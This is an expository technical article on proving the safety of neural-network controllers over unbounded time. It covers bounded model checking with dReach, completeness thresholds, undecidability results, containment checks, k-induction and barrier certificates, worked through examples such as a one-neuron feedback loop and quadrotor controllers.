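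Long horizons would soon exhaust a graphics card's memory, so Wu and colleagues split the horizon into segments and start each one from a box that encloses the states reachable at the end of the previous segment. In a 20-step lane-following test, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training from 186 to 25 seconds. As in the crude tool above, the boxes lose information about how the variables depend on each other, but training pushes the network towards behaviour for which this loss matters little.

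Some cells may still fail at the end. Wu and colleagues group them by the kind of violation, train a separate copy of the network for each group, and repeat this until every cell has a verified controller. In operation, the starting state determines which controller runs. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, a single controller covered 74.7% of the initial set, and several together covered all of it.

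With this method, they proved safety for 80 steps of lane following, compared with 8 for the best of five earlier training methods. For a car avoiding moving obstacles, the proof covered 50 steps, compared with 13. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, it also covered 50 steps, compared with 14 for fixed obstacles and 8 for moving ones. For a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, it covered 15 steps, compared with 4. Performance fell little except in lane following, where the average reward dropped to 214, compared with 383 for the best earlier method.

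The quadrotor horizons are short. Each step lasts 0.02 s, so 50 steps last 1 s and 15 steps last 0.3 s. The proofs also apply to a simplified plant, because Wu and colleagues replace the equations of motion with a small neural network that predicts the state one step ahead. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, this network has two layers of 16 neurons. Their guarantee doesn't cover the network's approximation error or the moments between steps, whereas a dReach proof covers every moment of each flow.

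In tests, the controllers also ran for whole episodes of 500 steps, from ten million sampled starting states, without any violations. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, an episode lasts 10 s, and the proof covers the first 0.3 s.

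## Why does safety up to a horizon not carry past it?

The difference between what Wu and colleagues proved and what they only tested matters because a closed loop can pass a bounded check when it is already heading toward failure. The one-neuron example, dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x) with |x| ≥ 5 unsafe, is simple enough that we can calculate when it fails. The neuron acts continuously here, and time is in seconds.

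### A slow escape

The state stays constant where x = 2 tanh(x), which has three solutions: 0, about 1.915 and about −1.915. Near 0, the plant pushes a small deviation outward with strength 1 and the neuron pulls it back with strength 2, so the deviation dies out and the equilibrium is stable. Near ±1.915, the neuron's output is so close to its limit that it barely changes with x. The neuron pulls a small deviation back with a strength of only 0.17, so the deviation grows at a rate of about 0.83 per second and both equilibria are unstable.

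A start at x = 2 lies just outside the upper one. The state rises slowly at first, to 2.11 after one second, 2.39 after two and 3.11 after three, then reaches 5 after about 4.0 s. If dReach runs with no jumps and M = 3, the correct answer is "bounded safe", but with M = 4.5 it has to return "delta-unsafe".

The system passes the check up to 3 s by a wide margin. At the end of the horizon, x is still 1.89 away from the unsafe set, and a delta of 0.001 shifts the end state by only about 0.02. But x covers the remaining 1.89 in the next second, after moving only 1.11 in the first three. A wide margin at the horizon is therefore weak evidence of safety beyond it.

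Starts closer to the equilibrium take longer to escape. If x starts a small distance d above 1.915, the distance at first grows like d·e^(0.83t), so the time it needs to reach any fixed size grows with the logarithm of 1/d. To get the whole escape time, we integrate 1/(x − 2 tanh(x)) from the start to 5. For small d, the result is

T ≈ 1.02 + 1.20·ln(1/d).

| Distance d of the start above 1.915 | Time until x reaches 5 |
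|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8 s |
| 0.01 | 6.5 s |
| 0.001 | 9.3 s |
| 0.000001 | 17.6 s |

Dividing d by ten delays the failure by about 2.8 s. No single horizon is therefore long enough for all starting sets, because for every horizon M we can choose d so small that the starting set |x| ≤ 1.915 + d passes the check up to M and fails later.

For long horizons, these starting sets become unrealistically precise. To pass a one-hour check and fail afterwards, d would have to be about 10^(−1303). Neighbouring double-precision numbers near 1.9 are about 2·10^(−16) apart, and even a start that close to the equilibrium escapes after 44 s. An engineer who knows this could reasonably trust a check up to one minute, but this relies on knowing the growth rate of 0.83 per second, which the bounded check does not provide. If deviations grew at 0.001 per second, as they might in a slowly warming battery, a deviation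 of 0.01 would take about an hour and a half to reach 3.

### Systems with finitely many states

Bounded checking can be complete for digital circuits. A circuit with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. The shortest path to a bad state never visits a state twice, because cutting out the loop would make the path shorter. So if no path of up to 2^n − 1 steps reaches a bad state, no path of any length does.

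*Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) calls a number of steps with this property a completeness threshold. The diameter is a smaller threshold for safety. It is the largest number of steps in a shortest path between any two reachable states. The recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path without a repeated state, also works and is easier to express as a formula, but it can be much larger. If a system can go from each of its 1,000 states to every other in one step, its diameter is 1 and its recurrence diameter is 999.

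Without a threshold, a bounded check that finds no failure is "inconclusive" (Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell, *On the Magnitude of Completeness Thresholds in Bounded Model Checking*). A threshold can also be too large to use. For example, a 32-bit counter that starts at zero and fails when it is full takes 4,294,967,295 steps to fail. Clarke and colleagues also point out that finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as checking the system. The smallest threshold is 0 if the system is safe and the length of the shortest path to a failure otherwise, so knowing it nearly settles whether the system is safe.

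The argument about repeated states doesn't work when the state is continuous, because a run may never repeat a state. From a start at 1.92, x rises and the system fails. From a start at 1, x falls towards 0 and the system doesn't fail. Neither run repeats a value, so the checker can't use a repeated state to decide when to stop. A finite system also has a maximum time to failure over all the starts that fail, but the one-neuron loop has no maximum, because the time to failure grows without limit as the start gets closer to 1.915.

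The finite number of states in a computer doesn't give a practical threshold beyond which a safe horizon guarantees permanent safety. If x is a 64-bit number and the controller acts ten times per second, counting states gives a threshold of about 58 billion years. The plant also isn't digital, so its states can't be counted this way.

### No algorithm for unlimited time

A threshold still trivially exists for any one continuous model, but computing one is difficult. The threshold is 0 if the model is safe and the time of its first failure if it isn't.

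Doyen and colleagues report that algorithms can decide unbounded safety for systems whose only continuous variables are ordinary clocks. Allowing the system to pause and resume its clocks is enough to make the problem undecidable.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that the problem is undecidable for ReLU network controllers, even when the plant only stores the network's output until the next step. In their proof, the closed loop runs a program with two counters. Its state consists of the current line number and the values of the counters, all whole numbers. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter unless it is 0, or jumps to another line if a counter is 0. No algorithm can tell in general whether such a program halts.

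Schilling and Zimmermann build a network with six hidden layers and whole-number weights that computes the next three numbers from the current ones. If reaching the program's last line counts as unsafe, the closed loop is safe exactly when the program runs forever. A network with one wide hidden layer is enough if it uses seven control steps to simulate each program step.

This result rules out a general formula for the threshold. If the loop has a single starting state and whole-number weights, a computer can simulate it exactly for any number of steps. If an algorithm could calculate from the weights how many steps suffice, we could run the loop for that long and find out whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do for every program.

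Failures are easier to establish than safety. Schilling and Zimmermann show that, for a class of plants that includes those switching between several linear maps, a search through one step, then two, and so on eventually finds any failure but never ends if the loop is safe. The same is true for a user who keeps raising dReach's limits.

The counters in this construction can grow without limit, but confining the state to a box doesn't remove the problem in general. Schilling and Zimmermann cite Siegelmann and Sontag's earlier proof that repeated evaluation of a network is undecidable even if every activation is cut off at 0 and 1. Such a network can store more and more information in the digits of a bounded number if its arithmetic is exact.

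### The exception for robust systems

Real controllers have limited precision. If each step added an error of one millionth to a counter in the program-simulating network, the counter could be off by a half after 500,000 steps. This suggests looking only at systems whose safety does not depend on such tiny errors.

Fränzle was among the first to do so. In *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999), he gave a method for hybrid systems with linear or polynomial equations that can fail only if safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Ratschan extended the idea to a very general class of continuous-time hybrid systems in *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* (2014). His algorithm stops with the right answer whenever small changes to the system would not alter that answer, and may run forever otherwise. He argues in a lecture, *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis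 of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), that this covers the cases that matter in practice, since engineers usually design systems to be robust.

Adding noise to the model helps because it keeps trajectories from lingering near the equilibrium. Suppose a disturbance can push x outward in the one-neuron loop at a speed of 0.01. Then every start above 1.915 can reach 5 within 6.5 s, however close to the equilibrium it lies. So if the disturbed model passes a safety check up to 6.5 s, the starting set contains nothing above 1.915, and the undisturbed model never fails. The disturbance therefore restores a completeness threshold, although we needed the growth rate to calculate it.

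Neumann (2025), in *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems*, shows how an algorithm can do without such a calculation. The algorithm decides whether a point ever leaves a given set when a continuous function acts on it again and again. It encloses the first few points of the trajectory in small regions and then tests for two outcomes:

- If one of the regions lies outside the set, the point escapes.
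- If all the regions together lie inside the set and the function maps their union into itself, the point stays forever.

If neither test succeeds, the algorithm encloses more points more tightly and tries again. Neumann proves that it stops for every robust case. In the sampled one-neuron loop, it would stop for starts at 1.9 and 1.92. It would run forever for a start exactly at the unstable equilibrium, because the trajectory from there never leaves, but an arbitrarily small change makes it escape.

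What counts as robust depends on which changes are allowed. Neumann's algorithm also runs forever on the function f(x) = 2x when the point starts at 1 and must stay in the set of all x ≥ 0. The point never becomes negative, but it passes through ever larger values, and a change to the function at large enough values could still send it below zero. For linear systems, Neumann removes this problem by first compressing the infinite space into a bounded one. Doyen and colleagues report that some other ways of adding noise to hybrid automata leave safety undecidable. So the claim that robust systems are decidable holds only for particular definitions of robustness.

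Recent work on proofs in logic shows the same imbalance between failure and safety. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, proved that every true robust statement of the form "some run reaches this set" has a proof in their logic, including statements that a run reaches an unsafe set. The result holds without any limit on time or the number of loop iterations. For safety, *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) requires the user to supply a loop invariant, a condition that every pass through the control loop preserves. Given the invariant, a proof of safety exists if the resulting proof obligation is robust.

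None of these guarantees gives a running time in advance. While a quasi-decision procedure is running, its user can't tell whether the system is a boundary case or the procedure just needs more time. Raising k and M in dReach doesn't provide the same guarantee, because dReach never searches for evidence of permanent safety.

### Tasks that end

Some controllers only need to be safe until their task ends, such as those for landing or parking. Wu and colleagues motivate their method with a drone that needs 50 steps to fly past a series of obstacles. They concede that a 50-step proof gives a clearly weaker guarantee than an invariant set, but consider it more pragmatic, since proofs based on invariant sets have been extremely hard to obtain beyond the simplest systems. This is convincing for the obstacles, because a drone that has passed them all by step 50 needs no proof that it will avoid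 them later. But the drone must also keep its angle within a safe range, even after it passes the last obstacle.

Reinforcement learning often uses fixed-length episodes, which also look like natural horizons. But the proofs by Wu and colleagues cover only 3% to 16% of an episode, so the evidence for safety over the rest comes from testing.

A bounded proof covers the whole requirement only if the task is guaranteed to end by the horizon. A timer that takes control away from the network can guarantee this. If the task ends with an event, such as touchdown, the engineer has to prove that the event happens in time or provide a fallback for when it doesn't. An aircraft that floats above the runway for longer than expected may still be in the air when the horizon ends. A cruise controller's task has no natural end, so a 5 s proof can't cover its whole requirement.

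For safety to continue past the horizon, the bounded proof also has to show that the final states lie where the next controller is safe, and that controller needs its own proof. Suppose the neuron in the one-neuron example has to work for only 3 s, from starts between −2 and 2. By then |x| can be as large as 3.11. If we switch the neuron off, the plant carries x from 3.11 to 5 in about half a second. If a stronger controller with u = −4 tanh(x) takes over, it can bring back any x below about 3.99, so the handover works. At 3.6 s it would be too late, because x could already be above 4. Safety after the horizon is easy to ensure for a parked car with the brake on, but it is another control problem for a drone that finishes its route in mid-air.

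The proof covers a repeated task only if each repetition starts inside the proof's initial set. A mechanical stop or a sensor check before each start can ensure this, and a robot arm can then make the same ten-second movement all day. Without a reset, a task that is safe once can be unsafe when repeated. If the neuron's 3 s task begins again where the last one ended, x may start at 3.11 and reach 5 about one second later. In training, the simulator returns the system to its initial set after every episode, but a deployed controller has to continue from wherever the last task left it.

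## When does a finite-time computation prove safety for all time?

A reset makes a bounded proof reusable because it returns the system to the proof's initial set. Some closed loops return there without a reset. Suppose every trajectory that starts in a set S stays safe until time T and is back in S at time T. The same result then covers the time from T to 2T, from 2T to 3T, and so on. We can prove the return to S by checking that S contains every state reachable at time T. If S also contains the system's initial set, the system is safe for all time.

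The argument works only if the state contains everything the future depends on. For a sampled controller, this includes the timer and the output the controller is holding. The simplest way to handle these is to make T a whole number of control periods, so that each repetition begins with a newly computed output.

### Containment in the one-neuron example

In the one-neuron example, we can take S to be the interval [−1.9, 1.9]. Its ends lie just inside the unstable equilibria at ±1.915, so x moves inward from both. After 1 s, a trajectory starting at 1.9 has reached about 1.88. Trajectories in one dimension can't overtake each other, so those from every other start in S end up between −1.88 and 1.88. All states therefore lie in [−1.89, 1.89] after 1 s without having left S. Because they are still in S, the same argument applies to each later second, and the loop is safe forever from any start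 in S.

dReach can do this check with two bounded questions, both with |x| ≤ 1.9 as the initial set and no jumps. Can |x| reach 5 within 1 s? And can |x| exceed 1.89 at time 1? (A clock variable in the model fixes the time.) With delta = 0.001, even the loosened formulas have no solution, so dReach has to return "bounded safe" both times. The solver still looks only one second ahead. Only the question has changed: it now includes where the trajectories end up.

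A containment check fails from [−2, 2] for every T, because a trajectory starting at 2 moves outward and never comes back. The same is true of the starting set |x| ≤ 1.916, which passes an ordinary bounded check up to 9 s but fails shortly afterwards. With a containment check, the user can reject this set without knowing how fast deviations grow.

The choice of threshold matters, though. If we ask dReach whether |x| can exceed 1.9 at any time in the first second, the correct answer is no. But dReach may return "delta-unsafe" however small delta is, because a start at 1.9 lies exactly on the boundary. Using a slightly higher threshold, such as 1.95, helps by leaving a gap.

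S doesn't have to be an invariant set. For example, the system dx/dt = y − 0.1x and dy/dt = −x − 0.1y moves a point clockwise around the origin while it slowly spirals inward. Let S be the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1, and let states with |x| or |y| of 1.5 or more be unsafe. The corners swing out of the square, but neither |x| nor |y| exceeds 1.31. After a quarter turn, at T = 1.57, the square has shrunk to 85% of its size and lies inside S. The containment check therefore succeeds, although it would have failed at T = 0.5, when the corners are still outside. The square and all the states its trajectories pass through by T = 1.57 form an invariant set, and the check establishes this without anyone having to describe the set's shape.

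### k-induction

Software verifiers use a related rule called k-induction. Anand, Murali and colleagues, in *k-Inductive Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, give it in two parts for a property P that should hold at every step:

- Base case: P holds at steps 0 to k − 1.
- Induction step: for every t, if P holds at steps t to t + k − 1, it also holds at step t + k.

The base case is an ordinary bounded check. With k = 1, the rule is the induction that we know from school mathematics.

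An induction proof that fails for one k can succeed for a larger k. Suppose the state is a pair (x, y) with both numbers initially between −1 and 1, each step replaces it with (y, x/2), and the property is |x| ≤ 1. With k = 1, the induction step fails because the state (1, 3) satisfies the property but its successor (3, 0.5) does not. With k = 2, the induction hypothesis assumes two consecutive safe states, which rules out y = 3. Two steps after the first state, the x-value is x/2, which is at most 0.5 in size, so the proof succeeds.

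The state (1, 3) can make the proof fail even though the system never reaches it from its initial set. Limiting the induction step to reachable states would require knowing which states the system can reach after any number of steps, which is the problem we are trying to solve. Limiting it to the states found in the base case would prove safety for just one more step. The induction step therefore assumes nothing about the system's history except that the last k states were safe.

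A set can contain every reachable state and still fail the induction step. In *Relational Abstractions for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari distinguish invariant sets, which no trajectory leaves, from sets that only contain all trajectories from the initial states. In the one-neuron example, where x starts between −1 and 1, the set |x| < 5 contains all these trajectories but is not invariant, because a trajectory starting at 2 leaves it.

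For the same reason, k-induction can't prove |x| < 5 for this loop with any k. If the controller samples every 0.1 s, a trajectory that starts at 2 is safe for about 40 samples and then becomes unsafe. Moving the start down toward 1.915 makes the safe sequence longer, but it still ends in failure. Proving the stronger property |x| ≤ 1.9 solves this with k = 1, because one control period takes 1.9 to about 1.899.

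Choosing the property is often harder than choosing k. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, recall a theorem that every safe discrete-time system has an inductive certificate for every k, including k = 1. A larger k therefore allows simpler properties to serve as proofs, but it doesn't make more systems provable in principle, and it adds copies of the system to the formula. For a neural controller, *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) gives the query, which contains k + 1 copies of the network and leaves the initial set out of the induction step.

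### From steps to continuous time

A hybrid automaton has no fixed step. If a step consists of one flow and one jump, k-induction removes the limit on the number of jumps but not the limit M on the length of each flow. Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari remove the second limit by replacing each flow with a relation between its start and every state that it could reach later. One of their examples is a circuit with a coil, a capacitor and a switch. However long the switch stays open, neither the coil's voltage nor the capacitor's distance from 5 V exceeds the larger of their two starting values, so a k-induction proof that uses this relation covers flows of any length. However, the relation may allow states that the real flow can't reach, and these can make the induction step fail.

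*t-Barrier Certificates* (Bak, 2018) applies k-induction directly to continuous motion, replacing the last k steps with the last t time units. An ordinary barrier certificate requires the motion to point inward everywhere on the boundary of a set. A t-barrier certificate allows boundary points where the motion points outward, as long as no trajectory can reach them after staying inside the set for the previous t time units.

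In the spiralling point example, the motion on the right edge of the square points outward wherever y is above 0.1. If we follow these trajectories backward, all of them were above the top edge at some moment in the previous 1.5 time units, and the other edges behave the same way. So a trajectory that has been inside the square for 1.5 time units can't then leave it. To complete the proof, we only need to check the base case, that trajectories from the initial set stay inside the square for the first 1.5 time units.

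Bak tested the method on a nonlinear oscillator, using Flow* for the reachability computation. Because this computation only follows trajectories near the boundary for a limited time, it can remain tractable even when the initial set is large. Bak expects t-barrier certificates to be easier to find than ordinary ones because more functions qualify.

### Elastic barriers

Gao and colleagues published a rule for dReal in 2019 that lets trajectories leave the set briefly. It uses a continuous function B of the state, which is negative on the safe side, and a positive margin ε. B is a (T, ε)-elastic barrier if it meets three conditions:

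1. Start inside: every initial state has B ≤ −ε.
2. Contraction: for some ε′ greater than ε, every trajectory that starts with B ≤ −ε has B ≤ −ε′ after time T.
3. Bounded escape: for some positive ε* no greater than ε, every such trajectory keeps B ≤ −ε* between times 0 and T.

B then stays below zero for ever. For the spiralling point, B can be the larger of |x| and |y|, minus 1.5. The square is the set B ≤ −0.5, so ε = 0.5. After a quarter turn, B is at most −0.645, and during the turn it never exceeds −0.186. The conditions hold with ε′ = 0.64 and ε* = 0.18.

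The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a trajectory reaches B = 0 at some time t. B starts at −ε or below, so there is a last time t′ before t at which B = −ε. By bounded escape, B stays negative for at least T after t′, so t is later than t′ + T. By contraction, B is at most −ε′ at time t′ + T, which is below −ε. To reach zero at t, B must then cross −ε again, which contradicts t′ being the last time it equals −ε before t.

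Bounded escape alone does not prove safety for all time, because the next round could start from a larger set than the one we checked. From |x| ≤ 2, the one-neuron loop stays below 2.2 for one second, but it ends that second at 2.11, outside the checked set, and passes 5 about three seconds later. Contraction prevents this by ensuring that every round starts within the checked set.

Random systems have the same problem. A barrier certificate for a random system is a non-negative function that is at least 1 on unsafe states and whose expected value never rises. Anand and colleagues point out that if the expected value may rise slightly at each step, the guarantee lasts only for a limited time. If the function starts at 0.01 and may rise by 0.001 per step, the usual bound on the probability of failure reaches 1 after 990 steps. They restore the unlimited guarantee by requiring that the expected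 value not rise over k steps, while still allowing small rises at individual steps.

The elastic barrier suits dReal because all its conditions leave gaps. Gao and colleagues prove that the solver must confirm any valid elastic barrier if delta is small enough. A confirmation is exact, like "bounded safe". However, the solver has to integrate the differential equations over the time T, which is not necessary when checking the direction of motion at the boundary.

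They demonstrate the rule on a system with two variables. The initial set is the square where both are between −0.1 and 0.1, and in the unsafe set both are between −2 and −1.1. The set B ≤ 0 is not invariant, and changing its size doesn't make it so. At t = 0.14 and t = 0.28, some trajectories from this set are outside it. But dReal proved with ε = 0.1 that none of them passes the level B = 1 between times 0 and 10, and that all of them have B ≤ −0.1 by t = 0.4. The unsafe states lie beyond B = 1, so the system never reaches them. (To fit the definition exactly, we have to subtract a constant from B, because the trajectories cross B = 0. With B − 1.1, the three margins ε, ε′ and ε* are 1.1, 1.2 and 0.1.)

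### Proofs for neural controllers

None of the systems in that 2019 work has a neural controller. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) apply a containment check to trained networks and describe their method as the first to prove safety without a time limit for neural networks that control dynamical systems. The method computes an enclosure of the reachable states for each control step. It stops with a proof when the newest enclosure lies inside the union of all earlier ones and none of them touches the unsafe set. This condition is easier to satisfy than a return to the initial set. It is equally conclusive because every state in the union has its successor in the union, so the system can never leave it.

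The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 ReLU neurons and were trained on three tasks. The verifier had 300 seconds for each network. The averages in the table cover only the successful proofs.

| Task | Control period | Networks proved safe | Average steps until the sets closed | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 0.1 s | 11 of 11 | 237 (23.7 s) | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 0.1 s | 20 of 22 | 467 (46.7 s) | 171 s |
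| Cruise control, sensor errors up to 0.05 | 0.1 s | 5 of 22 | 226 (22.6 s) | 124 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 (2 s) | 174 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 (0.027 s) | 67 s |

For the pole with the shortest control period, computing an average of 27 milliseconds of motion was enough to prove safety for all time, while the cruise controllers needed 47 seconds. Once the sets have closed, how long the guarantee lasts depends little on how far ahead the motion was computed.

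The results apply to models that advance in discrete steps, so they don't cover the moments between steps. The pole-balancing proofs also cover only the pole's angle. Bacci and colleagues removed the limits on the cart's position, so a controller could be proved safe even if it drove the cart off the end of any real track.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used k-induction instead. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between bounded checks, which can find a failure, and induction steps, which can prove that none exists. If both are inconclusive, it raises k by one. They tested it on Aurora, a network with 48 hidden neurons that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet.

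Amir and colleagues used k-induction to prove two liveness properties of Aurora. A liveness property requires that something desirable eventually happens. The first property is that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate in excellent network conditions. The tool proved this with k = 2 in a few seconds, by showing that two decisions in a row can't both fail to raise the rate. The second is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate in poor conditions, which needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours to prove. Amir and colleagues warn that the extra copies of the network can increase the running time exponentially.

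They also proved a safety property of the video streaming controller Pensieve, that it does not choose the highest resolution after a series of slow downloads. The proof used k = 1 and took about 20 minutes. With k = 1, the property concerns a single decision, so it holds at any time for the inputs that the query covers. The query covers only histories in which the last eight downloads all took the same time, between 4 and 15 seconds.

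These systems have no plant with differential equations. The query links consecutive inputs only by requiring their histories of recent measurements to overlap. This avoids the widening enclosures of a physical model, but the results are therefore little evidence of how well k-induction would work on a drone or a car.

More recent work extends k-induction to random systems and to very large ones. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses k-inductive barrier certificates to bound the probability that a neural controller stays safe over unlimited time, but the bound becomes trivial if k is too large.

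Alavi and colleagues trained neural networks to serve as k-inductive certificates for systems with disturbances. The largest system was a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables, and another was a traffic model with 1,000. Competing methods either didn't converge or ran out of memory. The trained network serves as the proof of safety, and the system being verified doesn't need to contain a neural network.

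They reach this scale by considering only monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state. For example, more cars on a road now never means fewer cars later. The unsafe set must also contain every state that is larger than one of its members. A verifier then only has to check extreme cases at the boundaries of finitely many cells. The one-neuron loop is also monotone, which is why it was enough to follow the two ends of the interval. Many physical systems are not monotone. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but such embeddings generally give only outer bounds on the original system, which may be too loose for a proof.

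Other work looks for invariant sets before there is a controller. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) does this for plants whose model includes a neural network. It approximates the largest set in which some choice of control inputs can keep the system forever. Such a set proves that a safe controller exists, but not that a particular trained controller is safe.

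### When the sets don't close

Fixed horizons are still common. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for instance, defines neural feedback systems with a fixed number of steps. Bacci and colleagues proved safety for all time by propagating reachable sets, so *Vancomycert* (2026) is too broad in its claim that tools using this method are "fundamentally limited to finite time horizons" because their errors compound. Compounding errors do explain many failures, however.

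In the sampled one-neuron loop, the interval from −1.9 to 1.9 maps into itself. But a crude tool that ignores how u depends on x fails to verify this, because its upper limit after one control period is 2.30. If we split the interval into 56 equal pieces, the tool succeeds, because the output varies little within each piece. With four state variables, splitting each range as finely would take almost ten million pieces. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the same trade-off for neural controllers in general, where coarse enclosures may be inconclusive and refining them can take exponentially many calls to the verifier.

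The shape of the enclosures also matters. For the cruise controllers, boxes were so loose that they included collisions. Octagons excluded the collisions but never closed, because they bounded the cars' absolute positions, which never return to an earlier range while both cars keep driving forward. Bacci and colleagues solved this by choosing shapes that bound the distance between the cars but not their positions on the road.

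Ignoring a drifting variable is only sound if safety doesn't depend on it. A drone's battery charge also drifts in one direction, but the drone crashes when the battery is empty. Here the search for a closed set fails because there isn't one, so trying other shapes won't help. Slow convergence is a milder version of the problem. If deviations shrink at a rate of 0.001 per second, a range of ±1 shrinks by only 0.001 in the first second, which is no more than dReach's default delta. After 100 seconds it has shrunk by almost 10%, but the solver has to compute the motion over a period 100 times as long.

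Fewer sets can pass the check when there are disturbances. At x = 1.9, the one-neuron loop moves inward at a speed of only 0.012, so a steady outward push of 0.02 would carry x out of the interval. With pushes of up to 0.3, the check can still succeed for intervals between about ±0.33 and ±1.51. Smaller intervals fail because the disturbance pushes x out of them, and larger ones fail because the neuron is too weak near their ends. If the pushes can exceed 0.533, no interval around zero works.

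Sensor errors similarly reduced the number of proofs for the cruise controllers from 20 to 5. Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the controllers remain safe, but some of the other 17 may well be safe too, because the method can't distinguish an unsafe controller from one whose enclosures are too loose or whose sets would have closed after more than 300 seconds.

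## How do barrier certificates prove unbounded safety of neural controllers?

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state, and the proof shows that no trajectory can cross the boundary B = 0 towards the unsafe states. Checking the certificate doesn't require computing reachable states, so loose enclosures of those states are not an obstacle.

### The three conditions

In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed three conditions for such a function. In the strict form that later work on neural controllers uses, they are:

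1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, the derivative of B along the motion is negative.

The derivative along the motion is the rate at which B changes as the state follows its differential equation. For dx/dt = f(x), it is the dot product of the gradient of B and f(x), so we can calculate it at any state without solving the equation.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a trajectory starts with B ≤ 0 and has B > 0 at some later time t. B changes continuously, so there is a last moment before t at which B = 0. The third condition makes B decrease at that moment, so B is negative just afterwards. B must then pass through 0 again to be positive at t, so that moment was not the last. The argument holds for every t, so the guarantee covers unbounded time.

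The original theorem only requires the derivative of B to be zero or negative where B = 0, which is slightly too weak. Suppose x starts at −1 and follows dx/dt = 1, states with x ≥ 1 are unsafe, and B(x) = x³. The derivative of B is 3x², which is 0 at the only point where B = 0. All the original conditions hold, but x reaches 1 after two time units. The strict condition rules this out, as does a second version by Prajna and Jadbabaie, which requires the derivative to be zero or negative at every state, not only where B = 0.

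For the one-neuron example, dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x), we can use the barrier certificate B(x) = x² − 3.62. It is zero at |x| = 1.903, just inside the unstable equilibria at ±1.915. B is at most −0.38 on the initial set |x| ≤ 1.8 and at least 21.38 on the unsafe set |x| ≥ 5. Its time derivative along trajectories, 2x(x − 2 tanh(x)), is about −0.039 where B = 0, so a trajectory that starts in the initial set can never cross that boundary and reach the unsafe set.

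This certificate fails the second version, because its derivative is about 6.1 at x = 3. Researchers still use the second version because it makes certificates easier to find. Any average of two functions that satisfy it also satisfies it, so convex optimization can search for a certificate if the certificate and the plant's equations are polynomials. A network with tanh neurons is not a polynomial, so this method doesn't apply to it directly.

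### Leaving room for numerical error

A solver with numerical slack can fail to confirm conditions that hold with little or no margin. For example, the state of a frictionless spring, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, moves in a circle around the origin. The derivative of B = x² + y² − 1 is exactly 0 everywhere, so by the second version no trajectory leaves the unit disc. To confirm this, dReal would search for a state where the derivative is positive. Loosening changes the test to a derivative above −delta, which every state satisfies, so dReal may report a counterexample for every delta.

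Gao and colleagues repaired this in the same 2019 work that introduced the elastic barrier. Their Type 1 epsilon-barrier has a margin ε and two conditions:

1. Every initial state has B ≤ −ε.
2. There is a positive number γ such that the derivative of B is at most −γ wherever B = −ε.

As before, the unsafe states must have B > 0. An epsilon-barrier is a strict barrier certificate with its boundary moved inward from B = 0 to B = −ε. Because B + ε satisfies the strict conditions, no trajectory gets past B = −ε. The minimum speed γ allows for errors in the derivative, and the strip between B = −ε and B = 0 separates the boundary that the solver checks from the unsafe states.

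As with elastic barriers, a confirmation is exact, and the solver will confirm any valid epsilon-barrier if delta is small enough. Gao and colleagues call the second property relative completeness because someone still has to supply B.

In the one-neuron example with ε = 0.01, the level B = −0.01 lies at |x| = 1.9, where the derivative of B is about −0.047. The solver searches for an x with B = −0.01 and a derivative of at least 0. With delta = 0.001, x² may differ from 3.61 by 0.001 and the derivative may be as low as −0.001. No x meets these loosened conditions, so the solver must confirm the barrier. With delta = 0.1, x = 1.9 meets them because −0.047 is above −0.1, and the solver may return it as a spurious counterexample. Spurious counterexamples become possible at a delta of about 0.026.

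The initial set also needs a margin, as in the containment check. For initial states between −1.9 and 1.9, choosing ε = 0.005 would provide one, because it would move the checked boundary out to 1.9013, where the motion still points inward.

Gao and colleagues tested the rule on a time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator. In this two-variable system, trajectories that start inside a certain closed curve spiral in to the origin, and those that start outside it diverge. Using ε = 10^(−5) and delta = 10^(−4), dReal confirmed that the level set of a degree-6 polynomial at 90 is a barrier. The level set at 110 lies outside the closed curve and is not a barrier. Level sets just inside the curve are sensitive to numerical errors. Delta can be larger than ε, as it is here, because it mainly has to be small compared with the inward speed.

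Some safe systems have no strict certificate. The frictionless spring is one example, although it never leaves its circle. Trajectories can cross the boundary of a strict certificate only inward, but every trajectory of the spring returns to its starting point, so one that crossed inward would have to cross back out. The spring is also not robustly safe, because the slightest negative friction would make it spiral outward.

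### A neural network that steers a car

The largest example in that work is an engine model with four variables and a conventional controller. A year earlier, *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) had used dReal to check barrier certificates for neural controllers.

Their plant is a Dubins car, a simplified car that drives at a constant speed V and can only change how fast it turns. It has to follow a straight path. The state consists of the car's distance d from the path and the angle θ between the path and the car's heading, which follow

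dd/dt = V·sin(θ) and dθ/dt = −u.

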